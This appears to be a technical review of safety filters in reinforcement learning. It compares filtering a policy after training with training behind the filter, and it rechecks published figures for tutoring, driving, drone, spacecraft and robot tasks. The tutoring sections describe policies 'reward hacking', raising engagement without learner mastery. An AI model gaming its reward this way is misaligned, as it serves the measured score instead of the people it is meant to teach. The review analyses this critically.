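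The filter in the second test must have replaced each blocked action with a good one, unlike the filter in the first test. If each blocked step had earned nothing, the policy would have received the reward of 0.6 on only 6.8% of its steps, for a return of about 0.20. Instead, it received that reward on every step. The study's two small tests therefore differ in their fallback rule as well as their length, and the filter loses all of the attainable reward in the first test and none in the second.

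MC-CPO earned 0.597 more than the filtered policy because it continued to take the bad action 30.4% of the time. With that share of bad actions, the expected return is

4.901 × (0.304 × 1 + 0.696 × 0.6) ≈ 3.54,

which matches the reported 3.538. The same formula gives 4.768 for the unconstrained policy, exactly as reported, so the assumed rewards fit all three methods. A filter that let the bad action through on 30.4% of steps would have earned as much as MC-CPO.

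Returns varied between seeds for the same reason: the training runs that took the bad action more often earned more. The share of bad actions under MC-CPO had a standard deviation of 0.281, or 28.1 percentage points. Each percentage point adds about 0.0196 to the return, so this spread alone should produce a standard deviation of about 0.55 in the return, close to the reported 0.553.

The two systems compared are therefore not equally safe. The filter bans the bad action outright, whereas MC-CPO limits average costs, which can allow some bad actions.

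However, MC-CPO does better on the learning-related costs. Its progress cost is 1.098 and its decoupling cost is 2.592, while both are 3.626 for the filtered policy. These costs are more closely related to a tutor's purpose than the share of bad actions is.

The progress cost seems to count only good actions that bring no gain in mastery and to leave out bad actions, since in all three rows of the table the decoupling cost equals the progress cost plus the discounted number of bad actions. For MC-CPO, 1.098 + 0.304 × 4.901 = 2.588, and for the unconstrained policy, 0.069 + 0.932 × 4.901 = 4.637. Leaving out bad actions would explain why the unconstrained policy, which teaches least, has by far the lowest progress cost. Part of MC-CPO's advantage on this measure comes from taking fewer good actions.

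The decoupling cost is a fairer measure because it counts every step with engagement and no gain in mastery. Subtracting it from 4.901 gives the discounted number of steps on which the learner gained mastery. This number is 2.31 for MC-CPO, 1.27 for the filtered policy and 0.26 for the unconstrained one. MC-CPO's learners made progress on nearly twice as many steps as the filtered policy's, even though MC-CPO took the bad action on almost a third of its steps.

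A possible reason is that several good actions were available and the filtered policy had never learned which of them would help the learner next. All of them earn 0.6, so a poor choice among them would reduce learning without reducing the return. If so, filtering after training did have a real disadvantage in this test, but it appears in the costs and not in the reward. The hacking index, which the researchers calculated in a different, unnormalised form for this test, was 2.406 for the filtered policy and 2.179 for MC-CPO. This difference is far smaller than MC-CPO's standard deviation of 1.909, so it is not clear that the two policies differ on this measure.

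### Larger simulations and student data

The larger tests use small neural networks as policies. In the first, a simulated learner works through 15 concepts in episodes of 100 steps. Two further tests take their prerequisites from records of real online learning. One uses a dataset of 16.2 million interactions from Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese platform, and the other uses XES3G5M, a dataset of 5.1 million interactions from a Chinese mathematics platform. The researchers reduced each dataset to 14 concepts.

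| Test | Method | Return | Progress cost | Demand cost | Decoupling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 concepts | Post-hoc filter | 34.64 | 0.917 | 19.02 | 27.14 |
| 15 concepts | MC-CPO | 32.73 | 0.871 | 9.69 | 23.14 |
| Junyi Academy | Post-hoc filter | 30.21 | 0.674 | 12.38 | 23.92 |
| Junyi Academy | MC-CPO | 29.27 | 0.707 | 12.38 | 22.28 |
| XES3G5M | Post-hoc filter | 34.64 | 0.917 | 19.02 | 27.14 |
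| XES3G5M | MC-CPO | 32.26 | 0.877 | 9.69 | 22.56 |

In all three tests the filtered policy earned more reward than MC-CPO, the reverse of the result in the small tests. With 15 concepts the difference was 1.91, or about 5.5%. *MC-CPO* reports the same figures for the unconstrained policy as for the filtered one, because the researchers applied the prerequisite mask to both during evaluation. Without an unfiltered policy for comparison, these tests cannot show how much a filter reduces reward.

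In the small tests the filter removed the bad action itself, but in the larger ones it removes only concepts whose prerequisites the learner has not mastered. A tutor can avoid those concepts and still assign work that is too easy, so the filter could not be expected to reduce the three costs. The larger tests do measure how much engagement MC-CPO gives up to lower them. With 15 concepts, MC-CPO halved the demand cost while losing 5.5% of its return, which is a good trade if the costs reflect what a school wants.

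MC-CPO met all three cost limits in the 15-concept test, but the unconstrained policy would have met them too. The study later gives the limits as 1.02 times that policy's costs, and it also allowed a 10% tolerance. A 25-concept test with new limits provides better evidence. MC-CPO met those limits with eight of the ten seeds, while the other methods met them with none. With the remaining two seeds, MC-CPO slightly exceeded the limit on the demand cost.

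With the student data, the limits were 0.9 times the unconstrained costs. Since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, a policy passed if it cut each cost by just 1%. MC-CPO passed on none of its seeds with the Junyi data and on 20% of them with XES3G5M. On the Junyi data, the demand cost did not change and the progress cost rose slightly.

Gains in mastery, which the researchers measured separately, favour MC-CPO more clearly. The average gain per episode rose from 0.729 to 0.862 (18.3%) on the Junyi data and from 0.796 to 1.226 (54.0%) on XES3G5M. This is the study's most direct evidence that constrained training produced a better tutor, rather than one that only scored better on the costs it was trained to reduce. However, the learners were simulated using material from the datasets, and none of the policies taught a real student.

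In the XES3G5M test, the filtered policy's return and all three of its costs match those of the 15-concept simulation to every digit that the study gives for both. The two tests are supposed to differ in the number of concepts and in the prerequisites that connect them, so identical averages over ten seeds would be a remarkable coincidence. The simulation may be insensitive to these differences, or one set of figures may have ended up in both tables. Either way, the XES3G5M test does not independently confirm the simulation.

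The researchers also searched the original student records for signs of reward hacking. They counted interactions in which a student answered correctly but the platform registered no gain in mastery. These made up 26.5% of the interactions in Junyi and 3.1% of those in XES3G5M. They interpret this as reward hacking in deployed systems. But a correct answer can also produce no gain because the student has already mastered the topic or needs several correct answers to move up a level. The counts do not show whether either platform chose exercises to increase engagement.

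### Weak and missing baselines

The study also compares MC-CPO with *reward shaping*, which subtracts a fixed penalty for costs from the reward during training. With 15 concepts, the penalty was half the progress cost plus the full decoupling cost. The resulting policy had the same return and costs as the unconstrained one, and the researchers conclude that such penalties are too weak to prevent reward hacking.

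The study's figures suggest another explanation. After the penalty, the unconstrained policy is worth 34.64 − 0.5 × 0.917 − 27.14 = 7.04, and MC-CPO's policy is worth 32.73 − 0.5 × 0.871 − 23.14 = 9.15. The penalty was therefore large enough to make MC-CPO's policy better, but training with the penalty did not find that policy or a similar one. This suggests a problem with the training run or its implementation, so the experiment is poor evidence against penalties in general.

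More importantly, the study does not compare MC-CPO with established methods for constrained training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an algorithm, CPO, that improves a neural policy's return while keeping its expected costs within limits. MC-CPO's costs have the same form, and the study calls CPO a widely used baseline, but the experiments include neither CPO nor any similar algorithm. They can show that constrained training differs from unconstrained training, but not whether MC-CPO is better than other ways of constraining a policy or how much its mastery-based mask contributes.

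The researchers removed only one part of the method for comparison, a rule that sometimes tries newly unlocked concepts at random. Without it, the return in the 15-concept test fell from 32.73 to 32.68.

### The safety-gap theorem

The case for constrained training in *MC-CPO* also rests on a theorem. It states that there is a problem with finitely many steps in which a post-hoc filter always earns less than the best allowed policy, whichever filter the engineer chooses. The filter has to satisfy two requirements. It may change the policy only in states where the policy selects a forbidden action, and it must meet a *support condition*:

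supp(F(π)(·|s)) ⊆ supp(π(·|s)) ∪ A(s).

Here F(π) is the filtered policy, A(s) is the set of actions allowed in state s, and supp is the set of actions with probability above zero. In words, every action the filtered policy might take must be either one the learned policy might also have taken or an allowed one.

The proof sketch describes a tutor with three possible first actions. The bad action earns 1 but violates the constraint. The good action earns nothing itself but leads to a state where the tutor can earn a reward R between 0 and 1. A "safe" action earns nothing at all. Unconstrained training settles on the bad action with probability 1. According to the sketch, the support condition keeps the filtered policy from taking the good action, so its return is 0 while the best allowed policy earns R.

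The condition does not prevent this. It admits every allowed action, including the good one, which must be allowed because the best allowed policy takes it. A filter that replaces the bad action with the good one satisfies both requirements and earns R, the same as the best allowed policy. The study refers to a supplementary appendix for the full proof, but the condition conflicts with the step that relies on it, so one of the two has to change.

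Because the example includes a safe action, the researchers may have meant that the filter can use only actions the learned policy already takes, plus the safe action as a fixed fallback. The filter would then have to choose the safe action and earn nothing, and the theorem would be true of this example. However, the result would again depend on a poor fallback rule, as in the one-step test, because a better allowed action is available in the state where the filter intervenes.

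The two-route example proves the theorem without this weakness. The policy first goes left, which is allowed, so the filter cannot change that choice. From there the system can earn at most 1 under any fallback rule, while the best allowed policy earns 6. Every filter that acts only where the policy selects a forbidden action therefore loses at least 5 in reward, even if it masks and rescales or always picks the best allowed action.

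*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) gave an earlier example of this gap in a small decision problem. Ordinary training leads to a route with a reward of 3 that passes through an unsafe state. A safety check added after training blocks that state, but by then the system can only turn off towards a reward of 1. The paper's method applies the constraint while learning Q-values, so the system chooses another route from the start, with a reward of 2. The constraint itself therefore lowers the reward by 3 − 2 = 1, and applying it only after training lowers the reward by a further 2 − 1 = 1, which is the filtering loss.

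Like the theorem, both examples show only that a loss is possible. How often a loss occurs in practice, and how large it is, depends on the task. The argument also leaves out filters that intervene before a forbidden action comes up. The drone filter of Autenrieb and colleagues, for example, changed an allowed command at the start of a flight to avoid larger corrections later. In the two-route example, such a filter could send the system to the right at the first step and earn the full reward of 6, but it would need to estimate future reward as well as safety.

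## How much reward does filtering after training cost in control tasks?

Engineers often add a filter after training because retraining takes longer. For a robot hand that turns objects, *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) reports that training a filter for a finished policy takes about 4 hours, while retraining the policy takes 28 to 30 hours per object. In experiments with simulated cars, drones and spacecraft, the reward lost by filtering after training ranges from nothing to more than half of the return.

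To measure how much reward is lost by filtering only after training, researchers train one policy without the filter and another with it, then test both behind the same filter. The difference between their returns may understate the loss, because in practice training with the filter may not find the best policy the filter allows. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that it can if the filter is perfect.

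### Cruise control

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues made this comparison on five simulated systems. A walker has to cross a line in time, using slow steps with a small penalty or fast steps with a larger one. A player keeps a ball bouncing with as few hits as possible. A car follows another as closely as it can without crashing. The other two systems, both from industry, are a voltage converter that must stay within half a volt of 15 volts and an oil pump that must keep the volume in a tank between two limits.

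To compute the shield, the researchers divided the states of each system into small cells and simulated each action from several points in every cell. They trained policies with and without the shield, subtracting 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each safety violation. They repeated the training ten times and evaluated each policy on 1,000 runs. Higher penalties made the unshielded policies safer but did not guarantee safety. Overall, policies trained with the shield outperformed those given it only after training.

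The most detailed figures are for a cruise-control policy trained under a penalty of 10. The "cost" that Brorholt and colleagues report in this table measures performance, not safety, and lower is better.

| When the shield acts and what replaces a blocked action | Score | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| After training, random allowed action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| After training, action chosen to minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
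| After training, action chosen to minimise the score | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| After training, allowed action with the highest Q-value | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| During training as well | 6,912 | not applicable |

Training with the shield improved the score by 11,371 − 6,912 = 4,459, or 39%. The best replacement rule, which took another 4,000 episodes of learning, improved it by only 603, or 5%, about one seventh as much. As in the two-route example, most of the remaining difference probably comes from earlier decisions that the shield allowed. A car that closes in too fast, for instance, may later have to brake hard and drop far behind. A policy that trains with the shield can learn to approach more gently.

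The number of interventions poorly predicts lost performance. The rule with the best score intervened 29% more often than random choice did, and the rule with the fewest interventions had the worst score. Using the Q-values that the policy had learned without the shield worsened the score by 1.1%, although the published table lists this change as an improvement.

### A drone on a figure-eight course

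In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found a much smaller gap. They simulated a small drone that had five seconds to fly a figure-eight. It received 50 commands per second and earned up to 1 point for each by staying close to the course, so the maximum return was 250. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the course, which made perfect tracking impossible. Their filter used a model of the drone to plan 0.4 seconds ahead. If a command would leave the drone no safe way to continue, the filter replaced it with the nearest command that would leave one.

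The researchers trained the standard policies without the filter, some of them with a penalty for each violation. For the other policies, they switched the filter on during training, penalised corrections according to their size, and started every flight in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting states. All the returns in this table come from tests with the filter on.

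| Training | Return | Training steps that violated a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best violation penalty | 210.3 | 67.0% |
| Filter on, best correction penalty | 214.1 | 0.22% |

The researchers report that training with the filter brought gains of up to 7.3% over standard training and up to 2.0% over the best penalised version, but the gains calculated from the averages in the table are 6.9% and 1.8%. No policy violated a constraint when tested with the filter.

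Adding the filter reduced the standard policy's return by 21.9, from 222.1 to 200.2. At least 13.9 points of this loss were avoidable, because a policy trained with the filter reached 214.1 under the same limits. A simple violation penalty recovered 10.1 of those 13.9 points. The other 3.8 are weak evidence that the filter itself has to be on during training, because returns had a standard deviation of about 14 across training runs and starting states, and the policies in the last row also had safe starts and correction penalties. Raising the correction penalty to 100 times its best weight reduced the return to 202.4.

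The policies differed far more in how they behaved while learning. The filter prevented almost all violations during training, which matters when a policy has to learn on real hardware. Some violations remained because the researchers had softened the constraints so that the filter could always find a solution. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies in a second simulation and flew them on a real drone, where the maximum return was 375. With the filter on, the standard policy earned 263.5, a policy trained with a violation penalty earned 311.7, and the best policy trained with the filter earned 316.1. Training with the filter improved return by 20% over standard training, almost three times the gain in the first simulation. The researchers suggest that the filter was more cautious here, so flying with it differed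 more from flying without it. The gain over the penalised policy was again small, about 1.4%.

### Docking spacecraft and a circling car

An older and larger experiment also found that penalties can partly replace training with a filter. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies on three tasks in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. In one task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

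The researchers tested four filters. Two switch to a backup controller when necessary, and the other two make the smallest sufficient change to the command. Each type has one version that identifies safe states with a formula and one that identifies them by simulating the backup controller. The table gives the share of test flights that docked successfully in the two-dimensional version of the task. The filter was on in every test.

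| Filter | Trained without filter | Trained with violation penalty only | Trained with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup controller, formula | 60% | 67% | 85% |
| Smallest change, formula | 61% | 68% | 96% |
| Backup controller, simulation | 73% | 91% | 92% |
| Smallest change, simulation | 49% | 78% | 96% |

Success rates are a fairer measure than returns here because the returns include deductions for interventions. Training with the filter raised the success rate by 19 to 47 percentage points. Penalizing violations closed between a fifth and almost all of this gap, depending on the filter. These results are for the learning algorithm PPO. With a second algorithm, SAC, at most 6% of flights docked under any form of training, so we can learn little about filtering from those policies.

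Later work confirms that the loss can be large. In October 2026, *FAITH* reported a test in which a simulated car earns reward for driving round a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. A policy trained through the filter earned 19.20 on average, while one trained without it and filtered only during the test earned 8.96, or 53% less. The filter was a neural network that learned alongside the policy, and it worked slightly less well in the second case, with 98.4% of runs safe instead of 100%. A worse filter may therefore explain some of the loss.

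*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares shielding with a method that repairs a finished system once for each new obstacle. In one test with obstacles, the shielded system earned a reward of 51.30, 6% less than the repaired system's 54.59. The shielded system succeeded in 97% of runs and the repaired system in all.

### Better replacements and corrected observations

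If most of the loss comes from earlier decisions, a filter could reduce it by intervening earlier. Jin and colleagues' 2025 look-ahead shield does this by updating Q-values with the shield active. In the grid with the new obstacles, looking two steps ahead instead of one shortened the route only slightly, from 1.062 to 1.046 times the optimal number of steps.

Jin and colleagues argue that, with a complete model, fixed obstacles and a long enough horizon, the updated Q-values converge to those that retraining under the shield would produce. The shield thus does a small part of the retraining during operation, each time it detects a problem. This slows the policy down. Steps averaged 1.15 seconds with a one-step look-ahead and 1.76 seconds with a two-step look-ahead, compared with 0.72 seconds for a retrained policy. Both test grids were small, and the obstacles were new to the policy, so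 the results reflect the changed environment as well as the filtering.

A poor replacement rule can even make a system less safe. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields for policies that manage diabetes. One shield used fixed rules and gave a large dose of insulin when blood sugar was high. The dose could push blood sugar too low, and the shield would then recommend a meal, which made blood sugar swing back up. Policies often did worse with this shield than with none. A predictive shield that adjusted the policy's action probabilities did better in most settings.

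Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, studied a filter that disturbed a learned strategy. Their policy controls about 65 small delivery drones per episode, flying fixed routes over a city. Every second, each drone slows down, holds its speed or accelerates. A near collision means two drones came within 100 metres of each other. The policy learned with accurate positions, but the researchers tested it with navigation errors of up to 60 metres, chosen to hide danger.

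They compared two filters, both of which start from the most dangerous traffic situation that fits the faulty data. The *action filter* calculates a safety margin from distance and closing speed. If the policy's action would shrink this margin too much within the next second, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that would not. The *observation filter* doesn't change the action, but gives the policy the worst-case positions and speeds as its input. The action filter did not measurably change the number of near collisions, whereas the observation filter reduced the average from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode.

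Zongo and Wei explain that the action filter accounts for only the next second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over a longer period. When they gave closing speed more weight in the safety margin, the filter intervened in harmless encounters that the policy would have resolved by itself. At the highest weight, the drones did worse than with no filter. The observation filter keeps the learned sequences intact. It also makes the policy slow a drone down sooner, because other traffic appears closer.

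However, the observation filter raised near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode when the navigation signals were accurate. It also can't guarantee safety, because safety depends on how the policy responds to the filtered observations. The experiment did not measure return or include a policy trained with a filter, so it shows how an intervention can disrupt a plan but not how much reward is lost.

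### Why the gap varies

In another of Hamilton and colleagues' tasks, the filter did not reduce reward because it never had to act. The policy had to keep a pendulum close to upright, and the reward was already highest when it was upright. PPO policies trained with and without the filter both earned about 988 out of 1,000 when tested with it. Training with a filter can also make interventions rarer. In a simulation of a drifting car, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports heavy corrections early in training and few later, as the policy learned smoother steering.

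When a filter does act, the loss depends on how much the policy's plan relies on actions that the filter blocks. In a simple task from *FAITH*, an object moves along a line and must stay within one unit of the centre, while the reward draws it towards points two units away. The best policy under the constraint is known and earns −219.37. A policy trained without the filter earned −230.45 when the filter was applied, so the loss from filtering was about 11, or 5%. The loss is probably small because both policies head in the same direction, and the constrained one only has to brake earlier. The circling car has to follow a completely different path, which may be why it lost more than half of its return.

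*FAITH* also measured the effect of an overcautious filter, using a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk without entering protected areas. The researchers added a simple filter with adjustable caution to a walking policy trained without one.

| Filter setting | Safe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Moderate | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Strict | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Strictest | 99.95% | 2,094 |

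The moderate filter prevented almost all violations and reduced the return by only 2.7%. The strict filter reduced the return by 10% and improved safety by about another quarter of a percentage point. The strictest filter reduced the return even more, with no measured gain in safety.

The way engineers compute a filter can similarly affect reward. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) compares shields that describe the same system in different coordinates. In a satellite task, a learned controller earned a reward of 0.786 with a shield in the original coordinates and 1.499 with one in transformed coordinates. It earned 1.123 without a shield, so the transformed shield improved on a policy that ordinary training had left short of the best.

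An extremely cautious filter can eliminate the gap between policies trained with it and policies trained without it, because both fail. In the three-dimensional docking task, one of Hamilton and colleagues' filters changed the policy's command at every step, so training with the filter could not help. With this filter on, only about 3% of flights docked, whether or not the policy had trained with it. A policy trained with a violation penalty docked on 80% of flights without the filter and on 3% with it.

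## Does training with the filter switched on close the gap?

In theory, training with the filter on closes the gap, as long as the filter blocks only what it has to. In experiments, it often recovers most of the lost reward. But the learner can fail to find the best policy that the filter permits, and a filter that blocks more than it has to reduces reward however the policy is trained.

### The filter as part of the environment

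A policy can train behind a filter without any information about it. If the filter makes the drone hover whenever the policy steers it toward the gap, the policy trains in an environment where steering toward the gap leaves the drone in place.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac, formalizes this as a *filtered decision process*. Let φ(s,a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a in state s. In this process, proposing a earns the reward r(s, φ(s,a)), and the next state depends on φ(s,a) instead of a. The process covers only the states in Ω, from which the system can remain safe forever.

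The paper's theorem requires a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if it could take the system out of Ω. Every training episode must start in Ω, rewards must be bounded, and the rewards, transition probabilities and filter must stay the same over time. Under these conditions, the system never fails during training, whatever actions the policy proposes. If a policy is optimal in the filtered process and is run through the same filter, it also earns as much as the best safe policy.

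The proof compares two equations for V(s), the highest expected return from state s. In the filtered process, it is

V(s) = max over all proposals a of [r(s, φ(s,a)) + γ E V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. In the original process with a ban on failure, it is

V(s) = max over all allowed actions a of [r(s,a) + γ E V(s′)].

A perfect filter leaves allowed actions unchanged and executes no others, so both equations take the maximum over the same set of actions. Each equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the best returns are equal in every state. A policy whose return is within ε of the optimum in the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe policy's return.

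In the two-route example, a learner trained with the filter on gets a reward of 1 for going left and 6 for going right, so it learns to go right and the filtering loss of 5 disappears.

The constraint still lowers reward. The result supports the paper's claim that safety and performance need not conflict only if performance is compared with that of the best safe policy.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the optimum. An algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in ordinary decision processes will also do so in the filtered one, but only if its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, hold there. For problems with continuous states and actions, algorithms rarely find an optimal policy even without a filter.

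### Two driving tasks

The researchers tested their approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, a car drives to a fixed point without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. They trained policies using SAC with each of the car's two filters switched on, one that simulates a fallback manoeuvre and one that relies on a neural network. They compared these policies with unfiltered SAC and with CPO, which limits the average cost. When the unfiltered SAC policy violated a constraint, the episode ended and the policy earned no further reward. They ran each method with five random seeds.

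The paper plots the returns without listing final figures, so readers can compare only their order.

| Method | Violations during training | Return in Goal | Return in Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with simulation filter | None | About equal to unfiltered SAC | Highest |
| SAC with neural-network filter | Fewer than either unfiltered method | About equal to unfiltered SAC | About equal to unfiltered SAC |
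| SAC without filter | Second most in Goal, most in Circle | Similar to both filtered policies | Below the simulation filter |
| CPO | Most in Goal, second most in Circle | Much lower at first, equal after longer training | Very low at first, about equal to unfiltered SAC after longer training |

Training with the filter earned a higher return in the Circle task, but the unfiltered car could have driven the same way, so unfiltered training must not have found its best policy. The researchers suggest that driving fast near the wall often leads to crashes, and that the filter replaces those crashes with useful experience. In the Goal task, the direct path is often safe, and the filter speeds up learning less.

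The comparison with CPO is less even than it appears. The paper states that all methods used networks of the same size, but its appendix gives the CPO policy two layers of 64 units and the SAC policies two layers of 256. The count of zero violations also covers only the driving policies' training, which took 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. It excludes the training of the filter's fallback policy, which had learned separately over 2 million simulated steps.

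The experiment supports the claim that training with the filter on can work well. It does not measure how much of the reward lost to filtering this training recovers, because it did not include a policy that trained without the filter and received it only afterwards.

### Different proposals with the same result

A filter can make learning harder by giving different forbidden actions the same result. In the drone example, the drone may fly towards a wall at no more than 4 metres per second, and the filter executes the allowed speed nearest to the one proposed. If flying at speed u earns a return of −(u − 2)², the best speed is 2. Without the filter, a policy that proposes 10 would earn more by proposing a slightly lower speed. With the filter, proposals of 10, 9 and 5 all result in a speed of 4 and a return of −4. A small change to a proposal of 10 doesn't affect the return, so the gradient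 is zero and the policy keeps proposing 10, which leaves the drone flying at 4.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. It does not contradict the theorem, because 2 is still the best proposal in the filtered process, but the learner has no slope to follow towards it. Random exploration can help if it is wide enough. If proposals vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 3, about 2% of them fall below 4, where the learner can discover that slower flight is better, but almost none do with a standard deviation of 1.

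If the best speed without the filter were 6, aliasing would do no harm, because the best allowed speed would be 4 and the filter would already turn a proposal of 10 into 4.

When an action consists of several numbers, the learner loses only part of the gradient. It can still learn whether moving along the edge of the set of allowed actions improves the return, but not whether moving inwards would. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated drone. After 50 updates with the filter on, its policy still proposed an unsafe action, and the nearest safe action was not the best one.

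Engineers can also treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and compute the gradient through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is part of the policy or part of the environment. Putting it in the policy does not remove aliasing, because moving a forbidden proposal closer to the allowed set still doesn't change the executed action. For some algorithms that learn only the values of states, such as A2C, the two designs produce identical updates. With other algorithms the updates can differ, and in the researchers' experiments aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy. One possible reason is that, with the filter in the environment, an inaccurate value estimate may slope where the true values are flat, which can accidentally help the learner.

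### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action. The penalty is often w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, where w is a weight the engineer sets. In the speed example, with w = 0.1, the penalty for proposing 10 is 0.1 × 6² = 3.6, and it shrinks as the proposal approaches 4. Once the policy proposes speeds below 4, training on the ordinary reward moves its proposals to 2.

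With a perfect filter, penalizing the policy for corrections does not lower the best achievable return, because the best safe policy can propose its actions directly and never be corrected. During training, however, a policy that explores at random near the edge of the allowed set will sometimes step over it and be penalized. A high penalty can therefore push the policy away from the edge, even if the best actions lie there. This may be why the drones in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' experiments received less reward when the penalty weight was 100 times its best value. For algorithms that differentiate through the filter, Markgraf and colleagues add a similar term directly to the policy's training objective.

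An earlier benchmark, from 2023, also favours penalties. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. All three types of filter prevented every violation, while the unfiltered policies still produced some after their returns levelled off.

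On average, replacing a forbidden action with a random allowed one earned more reward than projection or masking, and it intervened least. Random replacement tries actions from the whole allowed range, whereas projection repeats actions at the edge of that range. The researchers also noticed that an action at the edge often left few allowed actions for the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave the drone with very little choice.

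A fixed penalty for each intervention improved both replacement and projection. It produced the highest rewards and the fewest interventions, and the penalised policies outperformed the average unfiltered policy. Training on the action that the filter executed, instead of the one that the policy proposed, improved projection but made replacement worse. Algorithms such as PPO assume that their data come from the current policy, and a random replacement may be an action that the policy would hardly ever choose.

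The ranking may not carry over to other tasks. Both tasks reward the system for staying close to a safe resting point, so safety and reward hardly conflict. The masking method for continuous actions was also new, and it limited the policy to a box-shaped range centred on the middle of all possible actions, so the filter blocked safe actions outside that box. Masking avoids this problem when there are only a few separate actions to choose from.

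### A policy that cannot see the constraint

A humanoid robot shows why filtered training may need more than a penalty. Its policy, called a tracker, turns a planned movement into commands for the joints. If the planned movement passes through an obstacle, the tracker pushes the arm forward and the filter holds it back. The reward depends only on the movement the robot carries out, so commands to push further into the obstacle don't reduce it.

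Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, identify a second problem. A tracker with no information about the obstacle receives the same input whether a ball lies to the left or right of the hand's path. So it cannot learn to move the hand left in one case and right in the other, even if the reward favours doing so.

The CoFiT method continues training a finished tracker with the filter on. It gives the tracker additional information about the nearest obstacle, including its distance, how fast the robot is approaching it and which commands would move the robot away. The tracker also receives a record of recent corrections. Three penalties discourage large corrections, proposals that break the filter's rule, and situations in which the filter has to relax that rule because no command satisfies it.

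The researchers tested CoFiT on two existing trackers, TWIST2 and SONIC, and trained each version three times. The filter was on in every test. The table gives the share of time that some part of the robot was too close to an obstacle, and the average distance between the robot's body and the planned movement.

| Further training | TWIST2, time in violation | TWIST2, tracking error | SONIC, time in violation | SONIC, tracking error |
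|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 23.75% | 4.08 cm | 20.45% | 7.11 cm |
| Filter only | 19.31% | 3.77 cm | 14.20% | 12.63 cm |
| Filter and penalties | 15.48% | 5.45 cm | 13.38% | 13.57 cm |
| Filter and obstacle information | 5.01% | 3.54 cm | 12.40% | 12.53 cm |
| CoFiT (all of these) | 1.71% | 4.33 cm | 11.27% | 13.07 cm |

For TWIST2, training with the filter alone reduced the size of the corrections by 47% but the time in violation by only 19%. Giving the tracker information about the obstacles helped far more than adding penalties. The tracker with this information also needed smaller corrections than the one with penalties. Its reward did not encourage smaller corrections, so the lack of information was a bigger problem than the lack of an incentive.

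The theorem assumes that the policy sees the full state of the system. A tracker that cannot see the obstacles may receive different corrections for similar inputs, and the best policy it can learn may be worse than the best safe policy. The filter in this study also did not prevent every violation. Mohnot and colleagues attribute such violations to model errors, the time between commands and the relaxed rules.

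The planned movements in these tests passed through some obstacles, so a robot had to deviate from the plan to avoid them. This may partly explain why CoFiT's tracking error was larger than that of filter-only training. SONIC's error rose from 7.11 to 12.63 centimetres when it trained with the filter. The researchers suspect that SONIC drifted because it receives no feedback about its position in the room, but they did not test this.

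A real robot also reached towards a basketball, with ten trials per version. The TWIST2 tracker trained without the filter was in violation 46.85% of the time, and operators had to stop five trials because the robot thrashed. CoFiT reduced the violation time to 8.13%, and no trial had to be stopped. The real-robot test did not include a version trained with only the filter, so it can't separate the filter's effect from that of the other additions.

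### When a mask leaves only one action

Action masking avoids aliasing because the policy never proposes a forbidden action, but it can remove the gradient in another way. Suppose a mask leaves a single action a in state s. Rescaling gives that action the probability π(a|s) / π(a|s) = 1, whatever the policy's parameters are. REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, multiplies the return by the gradient of the log of this rescaled probability. The log is always 0, so its gradient is zero and the step doesn't train the policy on what to do in that state.

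Masking all but one action in a state does no harm if that action is the only safe one, because the policy has nothing to choose there. Later rewards still count towards the return of earlier decisions, so the policy can learn whether to enter that state at all. Masking becomes a problem when it also removes other safe actions.

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, studied an extreme mask of this type, with rules drawn from the policy's own past actions instead of a safety specification. The task was CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, with a maximum return of 500. The study divided the states into 256 groups. If the policy had taken the same action at least eight times in a group, and at least 70% of the time there, the mask forced that action in the group from then on.

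The mask removed the gradient on between 36.7% and 74.4% of the training steps, depending on the run. Every 50 episodes, the program updated the rules using all the actions so far, including those the mask had forced. About 68% of the final evidence for the rules came from the mask, and the program never withdrew a rule in any of the eight runs.

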